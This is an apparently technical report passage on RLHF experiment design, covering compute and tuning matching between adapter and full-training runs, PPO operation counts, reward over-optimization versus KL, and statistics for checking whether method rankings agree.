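Removing quantization entirely is often feasible because the adapters remain. At 6.9B, PPO with adapters and two shared sets of 16-bit weights fits on an 80 GB GPU. At 2.8B, the same setup takes about 12 GB, so a researcher with a 24 GB card could run the whole comparison at that size, both with and without quantization.

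## Matching compute, tuning effort and distance from the starting policy

A researcher who reruns a comparison without the memory savings also has to decide how long each run should last and how much tuning it gets. Researchers usually give every run the same budget, which can be defined in several ways.

| What the runs share | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Episodes (sampled responses) | Which learns more from the same number of attempts? |
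| Optimizer updates | Which improves more per step? |
| Tokens | Which learns more from the same amount of text? |
| Arithmetic operations | Which learns more from the same computation, whatever the hardware? |
| GPU-hours | Which gives better results for the same money on this machine? |
| Tuning trials | Which does better after the same effort to find good settings? |

Matching two runs on one measure can leave them unmatched on another. In Liu and colleagues' medical runs, full training produced responses more than twice as long as adapter training did, so it generated more tokens over the same number of episodes.

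To isolate the effect of a memory saving, the researcher should hold the data, the number of episodes and the effective batch (the responses behind each optimizer step) fixed. That also fixes the number of updates if each batch gets the same number of passes. To find out whether the saving is worthwhile for a given amount of compute, they should match operations or GPU-hours instead and let the run that uses less compute per response train for longer. A setup can fall short of the reference on equal data but match it on equal compute, for example if training adapters improves the policy a little less per response but uses so much less compute that the run can include many more responses.

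### Counting the operations in PPO

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. In full training, the backward pass takes another 4N, half to carry the gradient back through the layers and half to compute the gradient of each weight. Adapter training still carries the gradient back but skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so it takes about 4N per token instead of 6N. Thinking Machines Lab derives this ratio of two-thirds, and *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, uses the same approximation. The adapter's own matrices add little, raising the ratio from 66.7% to 68.2% for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at rank 16.

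For PPO with four models of N parameters each, separate policy and value models, and four update passes, the count per token is:

| Stage | All parameters trained | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the response | 2N | 2N |
| Policy, starting policy, reward model and value model each score it | 8N | 8N |
| Four update passes on the policy | 24N | 16N |
| Four update passes on the value model | 24N | 16N |
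| Total | 58N | 42N |

The five forward passes take 10N operations in both configurations. Using adapters reduces training from 48N to 32N, so the total falls by about 28%. If the researcher matches operations instead of episodes, an adapter run can sample 1.38 million responses for every million in the reference run.

Gradient checkpointing can cancel this saving because it repeats the forward pass in each of the eight training passes, which adds 16N. An adapter run with checkpointing therefore takes 58N, the same as full training without it. If only the reference run needs checkpointing to fit in memory, the gap widens, with the reference run taking 74N and the adapter run 42N.

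The operation count also matters when comparing methods. Dropping the value model removes 26N operations from full training, so GRPO with a KL penalty and four update passes uses 32N. PPO would use 1.8 times as many for the same number of episodes.

These figures leave out the optimizer's arithmetic and attention between tokens, which matters more for long responses. They also assume that every pass processes the whole sequence, including the prompt. On TL;DR, a padded prompt and summary come to 565 tokens, so a million episodes with a 1B model take about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations with full training and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ with adapters. Code that reuses the generator's log-probabilities saves one scoring pass, or 2N.

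*Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings from a small experiment that used PPO to train a simulated robot arm. Adapters reduced the operations per step by 30.2% at rank 1 and 23.5% at rank 12. Operations fell by 43–50% in the backward pass but rose by up to 7.3% in the forward pass. The saving was smaller at rank 12 because the network layers were only 400 units wide, which made the adapter large by comparison. The agreement with 28% is partly a coincidence, because robot PPO has no reward model or starting policy to run. The result still supports the reasoning that adapters save operations in the backward pass and that PPO's extra forward passes reduce the overall percentage saved.

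### When GPU-hours disagree with the count

Fewer operations don't always take less time. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed training passes on an A100 GPU with a batch of four sequences. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama at 512 tokens, the forward and backward passes together took 142 milliseconds with adapters and 104 with full training. Adapters were 36% slower, although based on the operation count they should have been a third faster. At 1,024 tokens, they were 11% slower. Ko attributes the delay to GPUs processing operations in sequence. Each adapter adds small multiplications that take time to launch but don't keep the GPU busy. Larger models and batches should reduce this overhead. The timings also leave out the optimizer step, which requires less computation with adapters.

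Quantization can widen the disagreement between operation count and running time. An NF4 base requires the same matrix multiplications as a 16-bit one, but its weights must also be expanded, which takes extra time. *QeRL* reports that, over complete GRPO steps on 7B and 14B models, adapters on an NF4 base ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of adapters on a 16-bit base. With NVFP4 weights and faster kernels (the GPU programs that carry out each operation), they ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times that speed. At the same nominal operation count, an experiment that takes 100 hours with a 16-bit base would therefore take about 111 to 143 hours with NF4 and 67 to 83 hours with NVFP4.

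Generation also takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. It accounts for only 2N of the 58N operations, but the GPU must reread all the weights for each new token position, so it often spends more time moving weights than multiplying. If generation takes half the total time and adapters shorten the rest by 28%, the whole run becomes only 14% shorter. In an extreme case, Lyngset and colleagues' robot simulation took so much of the computation that the saving had a negligible effect on training speed.

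A comparison matched by GPU-hours holds only for the hardware and software used. The researcher should report the GPU model, library versions, time spent on each stage and operation count, so that someone with different kernels can work out whether the conclusion would change.

### Smaller micro-batches in the same nominal batch

A micro-batch is the part of a batch that the GPU processes at one time. Full training leaves less GPU memory for activations, so the reference run often needs smaller micro-batches than the adapter run. Gradient accumulation keeps the batch size at 512, but the update can still change if the code normalizes anything within each micro-batch.

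PPO usually normalizes its advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues include this step in their recipe and call it whitening. Here is an invented batch of four responses, with one advantage each:

| Response | Raw advantage | Normalized over all four | Normalized in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.21 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.73 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | +0.73 | −1 |
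| 4 | 10 | +1.21 | +1 |

With micro-batches of two, PPO makes the second response more likely and the third less likely, the opposite of what it does with the full batch. Accumulating the gradients afterwards can't undo this, because the advantages already have the wrong signs. Random splits are rarely this bad. If advantages are normally distributed, about 8% of responses change sign with micro-batches of 16 and about 17% with micro-batches of 4.

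Ordinary PPO gives each token its own advantage, so a micro-batch can contain a single response. Normalizing advantages within such a micro-batch makes them average zero over the response, so a summary that was good throughout gets no overall push towards higher probability.

Averaging the loss within each micro-batch also changes the update, because tokens in micro-batches with fewer tokens get more weight. Changing the micro-batch size can therefore alter how strongly training responds to long summaries, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of adapters on length.

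Such errors may affect only one of the methods. GRPO normalizes rewards among the responses to one prompt, so its advantages don't depend on the micro-batch size as long as the code calculates them before splitting a group. A smaller micro-batch in the reference run could therefore lower PPO's score without changing GRPO's, and the rerun would show an interaction that the adapters didn't cause.

The fix is to normalize advantages once over the whole batch, before splitting it, and to divide the summed loss by the batch's total number of tokens. To check the code, the researcher can save one batch of responses and compute its gradient with micro-batches of 64 and then of 4. The two gradients should agree apart from rounding. Normalizing separately on each GPU causes the same problem, so a reference run on eight GPUs needs this check against a memory-reduced run on one.

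### Equal tuning effort

Each method should get the same number of tuning trials in each configuration. Testing three learning rates for two methods in two configurations takes 12 runs. If a method has an extra setting, such as GRPO's group size, that setting should be tuned within the same number of trials.

If one method gets more tuning trials than the other, its best score benefits more from luck. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 trials will be about 3.1 points above the true average, and the best of 3 about 1.7 points above it. A method with 10 trials would therefore appear to beat an equally good method with 3 trials by about 1.4 points.

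Two safeguards remove this advantage. The researcher selects settings on validation prompts and reports scores on separate test prompts, as Liu and colleagues did when they split a science benchmark in half. The researcher also retrains with the selected settings and fresh seeds. Retraining is needed even with separate test prompts, because a lucky seed may produce a policy that really is better on every prompt, although the same settings wouldn't produce it again with other seeds.

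The most likely source of bias is a reference run that inherits its settings from the memory-reduced run. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, so the inherited rate is too high, and one method may tolerate it better than the other. These numbers are invented:

| Configuration | Learning rate | Method A | Method B | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, tuned | 0.00003 | 58% | 55% | +3 |
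| Reference, inherited rate | 0.00003 | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Reference, tuned | 0.000003 | 60% | 57% | +3 |

Tuning the reference run removes the −7-point interaction that the inherited learning rate produces. Copying a published full-training recipe can likewise put an adapter run at a disadvantage. Lyngset and colleagues used one learning rate for full training and for every adapter rank. Their low-rank adapters sometimes took longer to learn a task, which could equally be due to an unsuitable learning rate or too little capacity.

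Using the same fixed setting for every run equalizes tuning effort, but the setting may suit some runs better than others. Huang and colleagues trained their DPO models with the reward model's settings and PPO's KL coefficient of 0.05. This made sense for their comparison of preference accuracy, but it doesn't show how well DPO would perform with its own best settings.

Even an equal number of trials can favour adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters work well over a wider range of learning rates than full training does, so a coarse search is more likely to find a good rate for them. If the best rate for full training clearly beats both of its neighbours, the researcher should test more rates between those neighbours, and the same number of extra rates for adapters. Tuning on shortened runs is also risky, because the best rate for adapters is higher in short runs than in long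 ones.

### Comparing quality at equal KL

Runs with matched episodes and careful tuning can still end at different distances from the starting policy. A method may score higher only because it has moved further, and moving further eventually lowers quality. Plotting quality against KL divergence from the starting policy shows how much quality each method gained for the distance it moved.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established this kind of plot. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a small model and measured its score under the gold one. With d as the square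 root of KL, the gold score under RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL coefficient). The score rises, peaks at log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. If α is 2.5 times β, the peak is at a KL of about 20. If a weaker reward model raises β by a quarter, the peak moves to about 7. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models do have a larger β, while α hardly changes. Someone who saves memory with a smaller reward model should therefore expect over-optimization to begin at a lower KL.

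*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL but stopped at different points on it. A difference in their final scores may therefore reflect only where each run stopped. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to other settings. It also found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6B policy as for a 1.2B policy, so a small pilot can help choose the range of KL to examine, though the paper tested only those two sizes.

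DPO can go on the same plot even though it samples no responses during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits win rates for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for response length changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

A recent successor adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

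$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that would be a candidate answer to a given prompt. When K is small, the KL budget limits the gain, and quadrupling K doubles the bound. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the preference data limit the gain, so moving further adds only the risk of over-optimization.

To test how the gain depends on data, they used a 70B gold reward model and trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both forms imply steeply diminishing returns.

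The result doesn't give a KL limit for PPO. With the 92,858 TL;DR pairs, the logarithm is at most about 12, but the 1.3B and 6.7B policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had KL values of 18 and 14 and still produced good summaries. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the starting policy and trained no policies, and Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling.

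### Two methods that swap places

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Both hypothetical methods below follow that pattern, but A's distance from the starting policy, measured as the square root of KL, grows twice as fast as B's.

| Steps | KL, method A | Win rate, method A | KL, method B | Win rate, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
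| 500 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 58% | 4 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 64 | 45% | 16 | 62% |

After 1,000 steps, A leads B by 58% to 54%. At equal KL, B leads, by 54% to 50% at a KL of 4 and by 62% to 58% at a KL of 16. A is the better choice for someone who can run only 1,000 steps, and B for someone who wants the most improvement for a given amount of drift, though B takes twice as many steps to reach the same KL.

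The same table shows how an adapter could appear to reverse a ranking. Suppose adapters halve the speed at which both methods move away from the starting policy but leave their curves of win rate against KL unchanged. After 2,000 steps, the adapter runs are at the distances in the 1,000-step row, where A leads by 4 points. With full training, B leads by 17 points after 2,000 steps. The interaction is +21 points at equal steps and zero at equal KL. The adapter ranking therefore doesn't hold for a full run of 2,000 steps, but the cause is slower movement, which a higher learning rate or a longer run might fix.

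The number of steps can be a poor guide to distance in real runs too. In Verma's 4-bit adapter runs, KL was 2% lower at step 100 than at step 50 for a 32B model, and 4% lower for a 14B model. These differences may be noise, but doubling the steps didn't quadruple the KL.

Comparing runs at matched KL needs no extra training if the researcher saves 10 or 20 checkpoints from each run. For each checkpoint, they generate summaries of the same held-out posts at the same temperature, estimate KL from the same unquantized copy of the starting policy, and score the summaries with a judge not used in training. They then compare win rates at KL values chosen beforehand, within the range all runs reached. A mid-run checkpoint isn't equivalent to a completed shorter run, because its learning rate hasn't yet decayed. Claims about equal compute therefore need runs planned for that length from the start.

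### What KL leaves out

Gao and colleagues object to using KL to compare how strongly different algorithms have optimized a policy. Some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. If the starting policy writes "cannot" 10% of the time and "can't" otherwise, a policy that always writes "cannot" adds about 2.3 to the KL each time the choice comes up, although the meaning is the same. A policy that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, where the starting policy would have given that answer with probability e⁻²⁰, adds only about 0.2 to the average KL.

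The objection applies to memory savings as well as to algorithms. A policy trained with an adapter and one trained in full may reach the same KL through different changes, such as longer summaries in one and better-chosen facts in the other. The researcher should therefore compare summary length and read samples from both runs at points where their KL matches.

A second plot, of independently judged quality against the reward model's score, is less affected by this problem. Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike on that plot than when they used KL, though some differences remained. All the checkpoints need scores from the same unquantized reward model, since quantization can change the scale of the scores. If B has higher judged quality than A at equal KL but the same quality at equal reward, B reached that reward with less drift, and there is no sign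 that it exploits the reward model any less.

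## Testing whether method rankings agree

A researcher who reruns five methods without the memory savings has ten pairs to compare in each configuration. Comparing the two rankings reduces these pairs to one number, which can be high even if the memory-reduced setup orders the most important pair wrongly. This is because the scores in most pairs are usually far apart, which makes those pairs easy to order. There is also little direct evidence on adapters. In the closest published test, three methods ranked in the same order with and without adapters on one mathematics benchmark, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

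### Three measures of agreement

Top-choice agreement means that the same method comes first in both rankings. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, call it decision accuracy and use it to judge small pretraining experiments. Kendall's tau puts the same count on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical):

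$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, and n the number of methods. Suppose the memory-reduced runs rank five methods P, Q, R, S, T and the reference runs rank them Q, P, R, S, T. Nine of the ten pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 90% and tau is 0.8, but the top-ranked method differs. Many papers report Spearman's correlation, which uses the squared differences between each method's two ranks. It is 0.9 for the same example, so a Spearman value and a tau can't be compared directly.

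| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| "A is the best of these methods" | Top-choice agreement |
| "This setup usually picks the better of two methods" | Pairwise agreement |
| "This setup preserves the whole ranking" | Tau |
| "A beats B" | The A − B effect in each configuration, and the interaction |

If every order were equally likely, small sets of methods would often match by luck:

| Methods | Pairs | Same order by chance | Same winner by chance |
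|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5 |

With three methods, even identical rankings can't pass a test at the 5% level. With five, a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more happens by chance one time in 24. Beating chance is a low standard, though. PPO is expected to beat an untrained model, so rankings that include both will agree to some extent however poor the setup is.

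### Ties

In the formula above, a tied pair adds nothing to C or D but still counts in the denominator. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. The correction fails if every method ties. For example, the three medical reward signals all scored 0.295 with adapters, so the formula would give zero divided by zero, even though a check should report that all the differences between them disappeared.

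Near-ties are more common than exact ties. If two methods score 58.1% and 58.0%, their order is mostly luck, but tau gives it the same weight as a gap of 20 points. It's more informative to put an interval on each difference and sort the pairs into three groups: pairs where both configurations clearly favour the same method, pairs where they clearly favour different ones, and pairs where at least one interval includes zero. Pairs in the last group shouldn't get a shared rank, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A clearly beats C.

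### How well a configuration agrees with itself

Two sets of runs with identical settings can rank methods differently. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a preprint, provides an example. It compares training methods in one code base, OXRL, using Qwen2.5 models and the GSM8K mathematics problems. The table includes supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions (SFT), DPO and three related methods. IPO uses a squared loss, KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO drops the starting policy and uses the average log-probability per token. Scores are the percentages of problems solved by the 1.5B model with all parameters trained.

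| Seed | SFT | IPO | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 53.90 | 52.54 | 51.33 | 49.58 | 36.85 |
| 123 | 55.19 | 52.16 | 53.22 | 49.43 | 38.06 |
| 456 | 53.98 | 52.01 | 48.90 | 48.22 | 41.09 |
| Mean | 54.36 | 52.24 | 51.15 | 49.08 | 38.67 |

Seeds 42 and 456 give the same order, but KTO beats IPO with seed 123, so two of the three pairs of seeds have a tau of 0.8. An adapter run with a tau of 0.8 against one of these runs would agree with it about as well as another full-training run does.

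Bootstrapping the seeds and ranking the methods in each resample shows which ranks are uncertain. In these data, SFT comes first in every resample, IPO beats KTO in 85% of them, and KTO beats DPO in 97%. With only three runs per method, these percentages overstate how certain the ranking is.

The expected agreement between two repeats can also be calculated. If two methods truly differ by Δ and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, then n seeds per method give

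$$P(\text{repeats agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 2 points and four seeds, two repeats agree on a 4-point gap more than 99% of the time, on a 2-point gap 86% of the time, and on a 1-point gap 64% of the time. For five methods spaced one point apart, average pairwise agreement is 80%, which is a tau of about 0.6. A memory saving that did no harm at all would still score only 0.6 on average.

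A researcher can estimate this limit on agreement by splitting the reference seeds into two halves and comparing their rankings. This somewhat underestimates the limit because each half has fewer seeds than the full experiment. If the memory-reduced runs agree with the reference runs about as well as the two halves agree with each other, the rankings show no sign of damage. But if the runs are noisy, moderate damage wouldn't show up in the rankings.

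### Full training and adapters at 3B

Li trained three methods on the 3B model both ways. The adapters had rank 16 and covered all linear layers.

| Training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 18.35 | 14.44 | 6.90 |
| Adapters | 18.04 | 16.00 | 6.90 |

The methods rank in the same order with adapters as under full training, so tau is 1, but this is weak evidence that the rankings agree. The DPO score under full training is the mean of two seeds (16.45 and 12.43), and the other scores come from single runs. SFT's lead over DPO falls from 3.9 points under full training to 2.0 with adapters. If every method varies between seeds as much as DPO did, the 95% interval for that change is roughly ±10 points. Li concludes that adapters had no detectable effect, which is true but doesn't show that the effect was small.

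Training also lowered the 3B model's accuracy under flexible scoring, which accepts answers outside the expected format. The untrained model scored 62.93% this way, but only 10.69% on the strict measure used above, which requires the expected format. In Li's original full-training runs, flexible accuracy fell to 44.28% after SFT, 42.91% after DPO and 40.56% after SimPO, a drop of about 20 points for each method. Because all three methods made the model worse, their ranking may be weak evidence about adapters in a setup where training works.

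Two of the adapter scores, 18.04 and 6.90, are also identical to the scores in the original full-training runs. With 1,319 test problems, the adapter run and the full run must have solved exactly the same number for two of the three methods. That would be an unlikely coincidence, especially since Li lists the same learning rate of 0.000001 for adapters and full training, and adapters usually need a rate about ten times higher. Comparing the saved weights would show whether the scores come from different models.

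### A near-reversal between 1.5B and 7B

The best-known result in the preprint is that the ranking changes with model size. The 7B runs used adapters.

| Method | 1.5B, all parameters | 7B, adapters | 7B, adapters, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

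SimPO rises from last to first and SFT falls from first to last. IPO beats KTO at both sizes, so the order does not completely reverse, although Li says it does. This is the only one of the ten pairs of methods that keeps its order, so Kendall's tau is −0.8. If the two rankings were unrelated, an order at least this close to a full reversal would happen one time in 24.

Both the model size and the training method changed between the two columns, so either could have changed the order. Li argues in two steps that size was responsible. First, adapters didn't change the order at 3B. Second, with adapters at both sizes, the order goes from SFT > DPO > SimPO at 3B to SimPO > DPO > SFT at 7B. The second step is good evidence that adapters alone don't produce the new order, since the 3B adapter runs didn't have it. But adapters might change the order only at 7B, and nobody trained all the parameters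 at that size. Li acknowledges this gap but considers an adapter effect unlikely because there was none at 3B, a claim that relies on the weak comparison above.

The missing cell is the one a researcher with a 7B adapter setup needs. Training SFT and SimPO in full at 7B would be a good start. At 16 bytes per parameter, each run's model state takes about 112 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs if the batches are small.

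Li also points to the size of the improvement, with DPO rising from 16.0% at 3B to 83.9% at 7B. But the untrained model rose from 10.7% to 75.8%, so 65 of those 68 points don't come from DPO. Something besides model size may also have changed. The listed training settings are the same, yet a 7B adapter run took about 335 to 362 minutes on one GPU and a 3B adapter run took 12 or 13. A model a little over twice as large shouldn't need 27 times as long. The preprint doesn't explain the difference, but the 7B runs may have used more data or slower memory.

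Answer formatting accounts for much of the reversal. Under flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7B and DPO leads, while the 1.5B order does not change. Tau between the two sizes therefore rises from −0.8 to −0.2. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of very reliable formatting. But flexible scoring usually takes the last number in a response, so the SimPO model may have kept generating text after it gave the answer.

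The comparison also leaves out the kind of training this report is mainly about. Li's version of GRPO was the best method at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but was not run at 3B or 7B because it needed two GPUs. None of the methods in the adapter comparison samples responses during training or uses a reward model, and every score is for mathematics problems with one correct answer. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about PPO on summaries.

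### When the test can't separate the methods

Li also tested models trained on GSM8K with MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. These are the 1.5B results:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.00 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 |

Five pairs keep their order and five reverse, so tau is zero. The five MATH scores are within 0.54 points of each other, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points from the choice of problems alone. Testing the models on the same problems makes the differences somewhat more precise, but the range is still too small to support a ranking. Li describes the result as an inversion, but it more likely means that training on GSM8K made hardly any difference to MATH scores. Rerunning the same models on MATH without adapters would probably change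 their order too, and a researcher could mistake this for damage from adapters.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues) found that small experiments predicted larger ones better on benchmarks where methods' scores were widely spread and repeat runs agreed closely. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divided the spread between models by the noise and found that this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks. It measured noise over the last five checkpoints of each run, which doesn't capture all the variation between seeds. For an RLHF check, the researcher can divide the spread of method means by the standard error of one mean. If the ratio is close to 1, the test needs more seeds or prompts before a ranking is worth comparing.

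### Different seeds that gave identical runs

A bug in Li's first runs made several seeds equivalent to one. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses seed 0 by default, and the OXRL code didn't change it. Nothing else varied between runs, because full fine-tuning of a pretrained model adds no new random weights and DPO doesn't sample responses.

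After correcting the fault, Li repeated the five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The order stayed the same, but SimPO fell from 43.44% to a mean of 38.67%, and DPO from 51.18% to 49.08%. In both cases, the original score was higher than any of the three new ones. The repeat at 3B was less complete. The seed-42 scores for DPO and SimPO match the original runs exactly, so they may come from those runs rather than new ones.

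The 7B results predate the correction. Li used two seeds, but SFT, DPO and SimPO each got the same score both times, so each method effectively has one run. Using the same data order can't fully explain the matching scores, because one of the two adapter matrices normally starts with random values, so different seeds should still have produced different models. The seed apparently didn't reach the adapter either.

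A larger experiment in the same preprint has a similar problem, which remains unresolved. Li trained 20 DPO variants at 1.5B parameters with five seeds each, and reports that 12 had identical final losses across all five seeds. Yet the accuracy table shows a spread of at least 0.6 points for every variant, which is hard to reconcile with identical training. No variant beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple tests, but that doesn't show they are equal. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points. If the others varied as much, the experiment could reliably detect only leads of about 5.5 points or more, and the best variant led by 4.1.

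Checking for this fault takes a few minutes:

- Log the identification numbers of the examples in the first few batches, and confirm that they differ between seeds.
- Compare the adapters' initial values between seeds.
- Compare the training loss after ten steps, to full precision. Identical losses mean that the seed had no effect.
- Treat a standard deviation of exactly zero as an error.

With PPO, comparing final scores won't reveal whether the data order changes between runs, because the policy samples different responses each time and the scores vary either way. Only the batch log would show that the order never changed, and a researcher who missed this would underestimate how much results vary between seeds.

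### Cheap setups that researchers checked by ranking

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human labelers in RLHF research. They ran each method on simulated preferences and on human ones, then ranked the methods in each setting by win rate against an older OpenAI model. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The study is a useful precedent because it validated a cheap setup by checking whether it led to the same conclusions about methods.

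Part of that 0.98 correlation comes from pairs that are easy to rank. The table in *AlpacaFarm* gives simulated and human scores for ten systems, ranging from GPT-4 to an untrained 7B model. Four of the ten, including these two, were existing models, and 30 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained, the correlation is 0.94, with one of 15 pairs reversed. The simulated and human results matched less closely on effect sizes than on rankings. PPO gained about 10 points over the supervised model in simulation and 11 with human feedback, but expert iteration, which trains on the best of many sampled responses, gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with human feedback.

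*AlpacaFarm* also shows why agreement on individual items doesn't guarantee agreement on method rankings. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But when this prompt supplied all the preferences, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, while people rated PPO higher, 55.1% to 50.7%. The prompt's preferences were more consistent than human ones, and the over-optimization seen with human labels did not appear. It reappeared when the simulation used 13 different annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. A quantized reward model could likewise agree with the full-precision one on most pairs and still lead to a different ranking of methods.

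*DataDecide* applies the idea to pretraining, on a much larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data mixtures at 14 sizes with three seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters predicted the better mixture at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6 and about 60 wrong decisions out of 300. Noise in the target ranking may explain some of the errors, since scores at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds by up to 2 points. For the same compute, fitting trends across several sizes predicted no better than ranking models at one size.

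They also improved some predictions by measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. On two coding benchmarks, this raised agreement from little better than chance to 80%. An RLHF researcher could similarly use a judge's numerical score instead of its win-or-lose verdict. Using the training reward model's score would be riskier, because it can rank over-optimized runs first.

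A fair ranking also requires tuning each method separately. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a pretraining dataset on a 125-million-parameter model. One version won at one learning rate and the other at a slightly higher rate. Across 23 datasets, using a very low learning rate in the small runs raised the Spearman correlation between their dataset rankings and those from tuned 1B models above 0.95. This probably doesn't suit RLHF. A KL penalty, for example, matters only after the policy has moved from its starting point, so a very low learning rate would hide its effect.

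### A high tau with a different winner

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested a large set of algorithms on TL;DR and on a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness. The abstract counts seventeen algorithms, but the table of win rates has eighteen. All of them trained a 2B Gemma model, with over 3,500 runs to search for good settings. It isn't a test of memory savings because there is only one policy size. But the table gives win rates over the supervised model as judged by a 2B and a 7B reward model, so it shows how a ranking can change with the judge. These are the leading methods on TL;DR:

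| Method | 2B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 64% | 68% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% |

Across all eighteen methods, 142 pairs keep their order, 4 reverse and 7 involve a tie, so tau-b is 0.93. However, IPO and REINFORCE tie for first place with the smaller judge, while GRPO leads by 6 points with the larger one. Most of the agreement comes from pairs such as GRPO and DQN, but a researcher choosing a method for a project would not have been considering DQN, which won only 32% and 35% of its comparisons.

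GRPO's lead may not be real either. Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, so the standard error of a 6-point difference is about 4.5 points if the errors are independent. They also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. The rankings change more between tasks. With the 2B judge, IPO ties for first on TL;DR but is thirteenth on dialogue, where it loses to the supervised model. Tau-b between the two tasks' rankings is about 0.56.

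Adding weak methods raises tau without making the test of the setup stricter. With five methods, reversing the top two gives a tau of 0.8, and so does reversing the bottom two, though only the first affects which method people will use. The researcher should therefore name the important pair in advance and report separately whether the two rankings agree on it. It also helps to report how far the method ranked first by the memory-reduced runs falls below the best method in reference score, since losing half a point matters much less than losing five.

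### A worked report for five methods

In this invented example, a researcher claims that a new method (A) beats PPO (B). Methods C, D and E are older alternatives. The researcher plans to use A against B as the main comparison and win rate as the score. After tuning each method separately, the researcher trains all five in both configurations, with four seeds per method in each configuration, for a total of 40 runs. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points.

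| Method | Memory-reduced | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 57% |
| B | 55% | 59% |
| C | 50% | 52% |
| D | 45% | 46% |
| E | 38% | 41% |

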